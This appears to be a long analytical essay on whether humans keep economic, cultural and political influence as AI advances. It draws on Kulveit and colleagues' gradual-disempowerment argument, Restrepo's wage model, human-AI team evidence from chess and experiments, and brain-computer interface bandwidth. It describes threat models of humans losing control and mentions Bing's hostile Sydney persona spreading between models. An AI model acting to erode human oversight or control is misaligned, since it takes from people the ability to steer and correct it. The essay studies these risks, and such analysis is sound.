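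Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so the economy is largely people producing things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that let AI choose investments and suppliers to outcompete those that keep close human oversight. AI workers are cheap to copy, and employers do not have to pay them a minimum wage or contribute to their pensions. People would also have less reason to spend years learning a profession that a machine might soon take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would make the machines more necessary.

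As people earn less, they have less influence on what companies produce. In the milder outcome, people remain rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive a universal income, but most economic activity has nothing to do with them. In the worse outcome, they cannot outbid machines for land, energy and raw materials, and struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very wealthy.

Culture has depended on people to spread its ideas and customs, so a belief that ruined its believers usually disappeared with them. This limited how much harm ideologies could do, though it never prevented harmful ones. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people.

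Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as a small early example of a cultural pattern passing from one AI system to another. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later AI systems. Even an unrelated company's model could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The example shows only that such transmission is possible, since the harm was slight and people did most of the spreading. Kulveit and colleagues also compare the possible future of human culture to the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence on the countries around them.

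Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has pushed states to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Their main evidence is "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police and soldiers would need its population even less. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out orders, but an obedient machine would do neither. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

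Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems would correct each other. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, they argue, the problem would move to the state. People who used to fund the government would now live on its payments, so it would have power over them just when it needed them least. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

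The weakest step in the argument is from being unnecessary to being powerless. Norway was already an established democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one, so oil revenue alone does not make a government stop listening to its citizens. Retired people in many countries do very little paid work but still have great political influence because they vote. These examples suggest that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. But no government has ever been able to do without its population entirely. Norway's still needs Norwegians to staff its schools, courts and army, and pensioners live among workers who hope to become pensioners themselves.

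*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that gradual accounts share the assumption that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. This is reasonable to question, because data centres need chip factories, power stations and investors who expect to make money. A country whose consumers were becoming poor, or whose institutions were falling apart, might not be able to keep building data centres. But a crisis could also lead a government to rely on machines even more.

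### Wages in an economy that machines could run

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a model of what happens to work after artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic. The model's premises are that AI can do every kind of economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, or "compute", and that the total amount of compute keeps growing without limit. This includes physical work, since computers can control machinery, and work that seems to need a human touch, because Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of one.

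He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing food and energy or making scientific advances. The rest is "supplementary" and might include crafts, hospitality and live performance. In the long run machines do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. If machines did only half of it, their half would grow while the people's half stayed the same size and limited growth. This is the slow-component argument applied to a whole economy. People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves.

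In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, the model reduces to a short equation:

Output = *A* × (*Q* + *L*)

Here *Q* is the total compute, *L* is the compute that machines would need to do everything people do, and *A* is how much one unit of compute produces. Each worker earns the value of the compute that they save. Total wages are therefore *A* × *L*, and labour's share of all income is *L*/(*Q* + *L*). If *A* is 1 and *L* is 100, the figures change as follows when compute grows:

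| Compute (*Q*) | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Nobody in the table becomes poorer, but people's work becomes a tiny part of the economy. Supplementary work does not change this, because it would be worth automating too if its wages rose high enough. Restrepo points out that in the AGI world "we would not be missed", whereas today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped.

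He also shows that, if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, and in a competitive market they would not end up in jobs where they produced less. The result applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose badly.

The condition about scarce resources matters because a zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to compete with data centres to buy them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he says, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own the land just as they own their labour. But people who own no land could still face Kulveit and colleagues' worse outcome, in which they cannot afford necessities.

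The model describes a limit, and the economy may be far from it. By the estimates Restrepo uses, a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and all the world's computers have a combined peak capacity of about 10²¹. That would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, in a world of more than eight billion people. If machines needed a whole brain's worth of compute to replace each worker, labour's share would stay close to 100% for a long time. They need much less for some tasks, such as arithmetic, but nobody knows how much they would need for the others. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise the model but describe its predictions as applying to a world with both AGI and abundant compute, so they are far from a forecast for the next few years.

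### Trade and ownership

Some people find hope in the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. It holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the better one still has to choose how to spend its time. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses this idea using the common comparison of humans to ants. An AGI far more capable than people might still gain from trading with them, since any work they did for it would free it to do something else.

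Restrepo's model supports this hope up to a point, because people in it keep working and earning. But their pay can never exceed what it would cost to do the same work with compute. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that machines will leave any kind of work entirely to people. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is big enough, it produces both goods itself and sets their relative price. So comparative advantage is a good answer to the fear that nobody will have a job, but it does not show that people will keep their influence. Someone who works for a machine-run company has no more say in its plans than most employees have today, and can disrupt it much less by leaving.

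People could also stay in charge as owners. In Restrepo's model, almost all income eventually goes to whoever owns the compute. He suggests sharing that income through a universal payment, or treating compute as a public resource, like land. Either policy could make people very well off without work.

It is less clear that owners would keep control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs because new sources of wealth were growing so fast that owning the old ones was not enough. Many aristocrats still lived comfortably on their estates long after they had stopped running the country, and humans who owned shares in an AI economy might likewise keep their comforts for much longer than their power. But the aristocrats lost out to other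 people, who mostly respected their property, and the owners of an AI economy would need governments and courts that still protected theirs.

The law could also require a person to approve important decisions, which would help if that person had time to understand them. Where approval slowed everything down, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". If some countries gave up the benefits of AI to keep people in control, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that legal limits will mostly delay the loss of human control.

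### How quickly organisations change

There may be more time than these arguments suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, not as a separate species.

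This reply and the slow-component argument both assume that one slow step can hold back everything else. People who expect displacement conclude that somebody will remove the slow step, while Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the whole process will be slow. Each side is probably right about some kinds of work. A new software company can start with very few employees, but a drug company cannot skip the trials, because the delay comes from patients' bodies and regulators as well as from its own staff.

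But Kapoor and colleagues do not want to keep every obstacle. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and they ask whether drug testing could become faster, perhaps with more of it done on computers. If reformers remove one obstacle after another, society will move closer to the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe. So if the argument about pace is right, people will have more time to reform their institutions, which could make a large difference, but they could still be displaced in the end.

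They also doubt that AI is as close to doing all kinds of work as many forecasts assume. They see "a growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This counts against Restrepo's first premise for now, but it is weaker evidence about the future. The group plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

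### What the labour evidence can show

Evidence from workplaces in 2026 does not show whether humans will be displaced. Anthropic's AI agents worked far more hours than its employees, but the company still valued its employees' judgement. King laid off the developers whose tools had made them unnecessary. Both companies are unusual, and an hour of an agent's time is not worth the same as an hour of a person's.

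Much better employment statistics would also leave the main question open, because most of these theories allow for good news early on. In Restrepo's model, total wages rise smoothly if a shortage of compute slows automation. If automation is instead held back by the need for new AI methods, wages can jump up or down, and workers whose jobs machines cannot yet do may earn a large premium for a while. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified projection, inspired by another economic model, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A year of rising pay would fit all of these paths, as well as the view that AI is an ordinary technology.

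Labour's share of income would be more informative than the number of jobs, since Restrepo expects it to approach zero even if everyone still has work. Only a long fall would distinguish his prediction from ordinary economic changes. To track control as well, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Both figures could be high even at a company that kept its entire staff.

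## Does a person still add anything when the machine is better alone?

To find out whether a person still adds anything, researchers have to compare how well the person does alone, how well the machine does alone, and how well they do together. Employment figures don't show this, because a company can keep its entire staff even when its machines would do all their work better, and a company that hands most decisions to machines can still decide better when a person has some say.

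A person can still improve the result when the machine does better alone, as an example with two estimates shows.

### Combining a good estimate with a worse one

Suppose that a machine and a person each forecast tomorrow's temperature. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, but the machine's errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1 degree, and the person's have one of 3 degrees. Somebody then averages the two forecasts, giving the person's a weight of *w* and the machine's a weight of 1 − *w*. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the standard deviation of the joint error is

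√(9*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 6*r* × *w*(1 − *w*))

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the best weight on the person is 0.1. The joint error is then about 0.95 degrees, so adding a forecaster whose errors are three times as large as the machine's still reduces the error by 5%. The error falls because the two sometimes err in opposite directions, and those errors partly cancel.

Giving the person's forecast too much weight easily erases the gain. If the two forecasts' errors are independent, the combined forecast is more accurate than the machine's only when the person's weight is below 0.2. Weighting the two forecasts equally raises the joint error to about 1.58 degrees, much worse than the machine's own.

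The gain also disappears if the two make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 1/3, the best weight on the person's forecast is zero. When the machine's forecast is a degree too high, the person's is also a degree too high on average, so the difference between the forecasts doesn't show whether the machine's is too high or too low. The person's errors could easily be that correlated with the machine's if the person learned from the same records, or saw the machine's forecast before making their own.

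The person's contribution shrinks quickly as the machine improves. In this table the person's errors stay at 3 degrees:

| Machine's error | Best weight on the person, if errors are independent | Improvement over the machine alone | Correlation at which the improvement disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 0.5 | 29% | 1 |
| 1 degree | 0.1 | 5% | 0.33 |
| 0.3 degrees | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.1 |

In the last row, the person still adds something, but hardly anyone would notice, and giving the person even 5% of the weight would make the forecast worse.

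These weights are the same every day. On some days the person may know something that the machine does not, such as that a lorry has been parked beside the weather station with its engine running, and the person's forecast then deserves nearly all the weight. People who recognise such days can be worth much more than the table suggests, but they can do a lot of harm if they often think they have special knowledge when they don't.

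### Mixed teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing both as teammates and separately. In 1993 programs could already beat almost everyone, and Vinge asked how much work had gone into helping a human use that power to get something even better. He wanted at least some tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, because he thought this could help IA research just as letting computers compete had helped AI research.

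Garry Kasparov tried this five years later, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In a 2010 essay, he describes playing the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a PC at each player's side. He called the format Advanced Chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. The software warned both players of tactical blunders, so Kasparov lost his advantage in calculation. The match suggests that a machine can narrow the gap between two people. But no computer played alone, so we can't infer that either pair was better than its machine.

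A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess let players team up with any people or machines they liked, and it included computers playing alone. Kasparov writes that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. The only machine to reach the quarter-finals without human help lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker machine.

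ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the surprise winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and just under 1400. Some of the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary computers and won the final 2½ to 1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong colleague. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process can beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who use their machines less well.

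People sometimes retell this story with the opposite moral. Nielsen (2025), in *When Humans Add Negative Value*, writes that the two amateurs always played the computer's recommended move, without any human analysis. Their own account, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), contradicts this. They chose a few candidate moves, either from experience or because several chess engines (programs that calculate moves) agreed on them. Each of them then explored different lines, and they compared the engines' evaluations. At move 23 of the decisive game, almost every engine rated the same pawn move highest, but the amateurs moved their queen instead, because this would force Dobrov to put his own queen on a bad square before he could advance his pawns.

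Kasparov's version is much closer to the truth, though he plays down how much the winners knew. Stephen had tested the opening of that game in hundreds of games on the server, and had found one of its key moves in a correspondence game a few months earlier. The winners also knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain kinds of position. Their ratings measured how well they played without help, which was a poor guide to how well they could direct a computer. A four-game final won by one point is also weak evidence about anyone's process.

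Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared freestyle teams with computers more broadly in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a 2013 engine to judge 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments in this series, between 2005 and 2008, and about as many by computers alone from the same years. Of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the 2013 engine's moves, 85 were by freestyle teams. But when Regan ranked the performances by the average size of their errors, the teams took slightly fewer than half of the top places. So the best teams seem to have found the best move more often than the best computers did, but made larger mistakes when they missed it. Some of the computers also had more time to calculate. The teams probably did have an advantage, but a smaller one than readers would expect from the stories.

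Human help remained useful for some years. Mixed teams still dominated the sixth tournament, according to Nickel, in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. The winning team's leader had written Rybka, then one of the strongest engines, and his wife, also an international master, supplied the opening that worked best. But Chow (2010), replying to a reader of Kasparov's essay in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, pointed out that the famous 2005 event took place two years before Rybka's sweeping success in the computer championship. He thought Advanced Chess had not caught on because the human contribution "keeps shrinking", and expected future improvements to come mainly from the machines.

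### Chess when almost every game is a draw

Correspondence chess is the best place to see what people add today. Players have days to consider a move, and the international federation lets them use any engine they like. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, insists that people still matter. He says in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) that his servers can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second but are "nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves".

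Edwards's best example comes from a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. He had prepared a bishop move that engines rated as losing, even after days of calculation, because it seemed to give up a knight for nothing. But when he made them start from a position a few moves later, after White had sacrificed the bishop, they rated White as winning. Edwards knew what to look for because he had written a book about that kind of sacrifice. He uses engines to test ideas, and says good players make them go back over lines the engines have rejected.

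Edwards is the kind of weaker partner the forecasting example requires. He is far worse than his engines at most positions, but he makes different mistakes and knows roughly where theirs are. His evidence is getting old, though, because his main examples of human ideas come from games that began between 2014 and 2017, before neural networks had made the engines much stronger. He also blames the Russian team's recent poor results mainly on sanctions, which have cut its players off from high-performance computers. If he is right, a good machine matters a great deal even to experts.

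The results of the final suggest that the human players contributed little. Of its 136 games, 119 were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17. Among the remaining sixteen players, only 4 of 120 games had a winner. Edwards and three others tied for first place with nine points out of sixteen. Each had beaten the last-placed player and one other opponent, and Edwards took the title on a tie-break. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, congratulates him but says that technicalities decided the title more than pure skill. The next final, which ended in 2025, had ten joint champions.

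*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments now end in draws. Nickel was organising a tournament to test a new scoring system that gives some draws more points than others, in the hope of separating the players again.

Edwards attributes the draws to skilled people who have learned to work with their machines, and challenges doubters to prove that an engine on a laptop would do as well. A tournament organiser could test this by secretly entering an engine that plays without human help. If it also drew nearly every game, the other players' work would make no visible difference.

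Even that result may understate what people can add in other fields. A chess game seems to end in a draw when both sides play well enough, so a person who slightly improved an engine's moves would gain almost nothing. Drug design and software development have no such limit in sight. Chess does show that people can go on improving a machine's results after it has overtaken the best of them. They did so for roughly ten years after 1997, and perhaps longer, a small example of the interim that Licklider expected.

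### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

The broadest evidence outside chess comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched more than 5,000 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same task. These experiments gave 370 separate results. Most of the AI systems tested were much weaker than today's, so the study is best read as history, but the pattern it found may also hold for newer systems.

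To compare such different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A *g* of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other. Positive numbers here favour the human and AI together:

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
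| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did considerably better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This helps explain why people disagree about AI at work. A manager who compares staff with and without an AI system will see a clear gain, and may never check whether the system would have done even better by itself.

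People and AI working together did significantly better on creative tasks than on decisions. But there were only 34 results for creative tasks, and their average gain over either side working alone could easily be due to chance. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the research, implies more certainty than these results support when it says that collaborations on many creative tasks were often better than either side working independently.

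The most important finding is the split by whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. It is clearest in an experiment Vaccaro and colleagues describe, where the same kind of participants used the same interface for different tasks. People identified 81% of birds from photographs and the AI identified 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time and people only 55%, barely better than chance. Together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone.

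The people in the second task may still have had something to add. If the errors were independent, at least one of the two, the person or the AI, would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and about 95% of the birds. Someone who always knew which to believe could have reached those figures. People working with the AI got most of the possible improvement on the birds, but on the reviews they did worse than the AI alone.

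Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People who overruled a mostly accurate AI were usually mistaken. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

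In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says human-AI combinations work best when each side does what it does better than the other. That would mean dividing up the task in advance, much as Licklider proposed. The advice is sensible, but it was tried in only three of the experiments. Their average gain was small, and so uncertain that the true effect could have been a loss.

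The overall figure may be too gloomy, for two reasons. The study could include only tasks that both the person and the AI could attempt alone, so it left out problems that neither could solve without the other, where Engelbart would have looked for the largest gains. It also compared the pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone, which is a slightly unfair standard because the higher score is sometimes due to luck. But neither reason explains why the pair did so much worse when the AI was the stronger partner.

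### Learning when to trust the machine

The participants may have had no chance to learn when to trust the machine. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the experimental designs in the same 74 papers. A typical participant attended one session, worked through about 30 cases without any practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case.

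Synergy averaged 0.12 when participants had this feedback and −0.17 when they did not. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Synergy then averaged 0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, so it seems reasonable that people need to see some results before they can make good use of one.

Berger and colleagues rightly call these findings tentative. The figure of 0.3 comes from only 24 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. In three studies with data on individual cases, people learned to side with the better-performing AI when they had enough information to see that it was better. This makes the finding less encouraging for human judgement, because learning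 only to agree would bring the pair's score closer to the AI's but could not raise it above that.

Taking the decision away from the person is a more reliable way to get synergy. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when someone statistically combines independent judgements from people and machines. The person gives an opinion without seeing the machine's, and a formula gives it the right weight. This puts the forecasting example into practice, and suggests that people often have useful information but are bad at deciding how much it should count.

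This result is awkward for anyone who wants to keep humans in charge, because if the best weight on the person is 0.1, the person improves the outcome but almost never determines it. The usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides, keeps the person in control but makes decisions somewhat less accurate. An organisation should know about this loss of accuracy, but may accept it, for example because it wants someone to be answerable for the decision.

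Two medical trials fit the earlier pattern, with doctors who used a chatbot doing no better than the chatbot alone. Nielsen describes a 2024 trial at the University of Virginia in which doctors diagnosing difficult cases scored about 76% with or without ChatGPT, while ChatGPT alone scored over 92%. In a 2025 Stanford trial on managing patients' treatment, doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, and both did better than doctors who had only the internet.

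The doctors in these trials worked from written cases. Someone had already done a large part of a doctor's job by talking to the patient, deciding what to examine and writing down the facts that seemed to matter. A chatbot that does well with a good summary may do much worse with a frightened patient who leaves out the most important symptom. But today's models are far stronger than those tested, so the gap on written cases has probably grown.

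### Mathematics and software in 2026

Until recently, humans were clearly the stronger partner in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November shows how far this has changed. Levent Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By this account, Alpöge helped choose the direction but could no longer keep up by the end of the project.

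It is hard to say how much Alpöge's guidance helped, because nobody gave Claude the same problem and computing power without him, or with a less expert mathematician. Claude might have failed without him, or succeeded a month later. A few good hints early in a long search can save an enormous amount of work, much as a small choice in Ashby's examples could determine a very large one. But the person giving them may contribute only for a short time, and a later model may not need the hints.

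People did not have to check the steps, either. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Even at one line per second, faster than anyone could follow a proof, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later. Mathematicians may still learn a lot from the proof, but they could be certain that the theorem was true before any of them understood why.

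AI has increased the amount of coding much more than the amount of finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

The slow-component argument offers one explanation. If writing code made up about 36% of the work behind a release, and nothing else got faster, then writing code 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) would produce about 30% more releases. The rest of the work would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it with users and agreeing that it is ready. This is a rough illustration, since 180% was the largest increase, not the average.

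People don't necessarily add much value in all those other steps. Some may be slow only because a person has to do them. Programmers may also have used AI to write code that nobody needed, which would raise their activity without improving the product. The download figures suggest another limit. Developers can release far more programs than before, but users have only so much time and attention, and they still have to want the programs.

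### How long the human share will last

Nielsen distinguishes agency, which is deciding that something should be done, from judgement, which is choosing how to do it and whether the result is good. He thinks the value of human judgement is falling rapidly, while agency remains essential for now. He expects that most competent people will start to make an AI system's work worse while a few exceptional ones can still improve it. For example, he imagines Steven Spielberg directing films made entirely by AI.

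Edwards fits this description, since he worked for more than a decade just to reach the final. If most fields go the same way, people might still add something in every one of them, but those people would be a few thousand specialists.

Even when people improve the result, the improvement may not justify the cost. In another of Nielsen's examples, an AI system is right 95% of the time alone and 96% of the time with half an hour of human work on each case. That means 50 hours of work for every error that people prevent. A hospital might gladly pay for this to avoid missing a cancer, but no company would pay for it to correct the spelling in its internal emails.

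Human judgement is probably most at risk of being replaced where answers are easy to check. Quick, reliable feedback seems to help people learn when to overrule a machine, but developers can use the same feedback to train the machine. By the time people have learned where a system makes mistakes, a new version may no longer make them. Edwards's preparation against Lobanov worked because the engines' blind spot lasted long enough for him to use it.

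People have more to add in open-ended work, where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. Kapoor and colleagues and METR both found AI systems weak at tasks of this kind. If the pattern from the 2020 to 2023 experiments holds, a person and a machine together should do better on these tasks than either alone. This is a reason to give people a real part in the work now, but it depends on the machines' present weaknesses, and chess players could have made a similar argument in 2005. The advantage may last longer in research or politics than it did in chess, because it takes years to find out whether a research programme or a policy was a good idea. But people who hand over more and more of the work may lose the skills they need to contribute.

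When people choose goals, however, a better machine does not automatically make their choice less relevant. Tomorrow's temperature is the same whoever forecasts it, so a forecaster can simply be less accurate than a machine. But when a family tells an architect what kind of house they want, their wishes are part of what makes a design right. The architect may know that they will regret the open-plan kitchen, and an AI system might predict their regrets even better. It would still be trying to work out what is good for them, and they could reasonably insist on making their own mistakes. Even if they are worse designers, they have a say as long as the architect or the machine continues to take instructions from them.

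## How much information can pass between a brain and a computer?

Whatever people still add to a machine's work has to get from their heads into the machine. Musk and other advocates of merging think the slowness of this connection is people's main limitation. Their view assumes that people have far more going on in their heads than they can type, and that a faster connection could transmit it. If that is wrong, even a perfect implant would do little more for a healthy person than a good keyboard does.

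### Bostrom's argument about input

Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to lead to superintelligence. He reasoned in four steps:

1. Brain surgery is risky. Electrodes can cause infections and bleeding, slip out of place, or impair thinking. In one study, Parkinson's patients with implants deep in the brain did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. People with a severe disability may accept such risks, but healthy people would want a very large benefit in return.
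2. Healthy people already have a fast connection. The retina can send nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. People can therefore get most of the benefits of an implant from a computer outside the body.
3. Sending in more information would not make people think or learn faster, unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it improved as well.
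4. Those parts are almost the whole brain. Anyone who could build an artificial replacement for them would already have a human-level AI, and could run it in a metal case without operating on anybody.

The first step will probably weaken with time, since several companies are trying to avoid surgery or make it safer. The second and third are stronger. A faster internet connection doesn't help anyone understand a difficult book sooner, and it is hard to see why a cable into the brain would. The fourth step is hasty, because an engineer might improve one part of the brain and leave the rest alone. Someone who never forgot what they read might reason considerably better, even at the same speed. So Bostrom gives good reasons to doubt that extra input alone would make anyone superintelligent, but he doesn't rule out smaller gains.

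In 1993, Vinge thought direct links to the brain were feasible at low speeds, because people learn so flexibly that engineers might not have to choose exactly the right nerve cells. Even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients who would otherwise have to select everything from menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry about 1 million bits per second, but engineers would first need to know the fine structure of the visual system and then place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

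That link would use a path the brain already has. Vinge thought that adding a new high-speed channel would be "vastly more intractable", and was certain that simply inserting a grid of receivers into a brain would not work. He thought it might work if the grid were there while the brain was forming, so that the brain could organise itself around the new signals. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, which in the long run might produce animals with additional senses.

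### Ten bits per second

One reply to Bostrom is that he focused on input to the brain when he should have focused on output. People take in millions of bits per second through their eyes but send out only a few through their fingers, so an implant could help with output. Musk has given this as Neuralink's purpose, saying "You just can't communicate through your fingers." The imbalance is real, but its importance depends on how much more information people have to send than their fingers can convey.

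*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how fast people can make choices that affect what they are doing. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister described this rate as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. Choosing one of about a thousand possible actions takes 10 binary decisions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Their main example is a very good typist, who types 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry about 5 bits. But English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter, and each character carries only about 1 bit on average. With 5 characters to a word, the typist's rate is

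2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't affect the text. It also assumes the text is ordinary English. Typists are drastically slower when copying random letters.

Slow fingers could explain this result, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. Tommy Cherry did this in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and then took about 7.5 seconds to solve the cube. If hands were much slower than minds, he would have spent nearly all of his time turning the cube.

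Other tasks give similar figures. The world's best memorisers take in about 5 bits per second from a list of binary digits and 18 from a shuffled pack of cards. The rate for reading is 28 to 45, and for recognising objects 30 to 50. The figure of 10 is therefore only an order of magnitude, but all these rates are far below that of the optic nerve, which Vinge estimated at 1 million bits per second and Zheng and Meister put at 100 million at most. Even the lower figure is 100,000 times what people seem to use. At 10 bits per second, someone who learned without sleeping for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

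Zheng and Meister conclude that people's inner lives only seem much richer than anything they can express. They call this impression "the Musk illusion" and predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, slow enough that he could use a telephone instead.

### What the critics dispute

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher" rate. But he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

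In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics estimates the information needed to describe a person's posture. He considers 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, measured ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. He also imagines a game in which a player shoots at the left basket on seeing a picture of a cat and at the right one on seeing a dog. Each shot expresses a 1-bit decision, but the player's experience of aiming and throwing involves far more information.

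Angle sells high-speed implants, but he has a good point about patients. Someone who wants to feel their own arm move again will not be satisfied with telling a robot to pour a beer. However, his figure counts every possible combination of joint positions, and people don't choose most of these one by one. The figure shows that a body needs a fast connection to its brain. But people direct an AI system mostly through conscious choices, and Angle accepts a limit of 10 to 50 bits per second for those.

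Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Speech carries about 39 bits per second counted by sounds and about 13 counted by words, according to figures collected in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). Counting words comes closer to measuring what a speaker decides to say.

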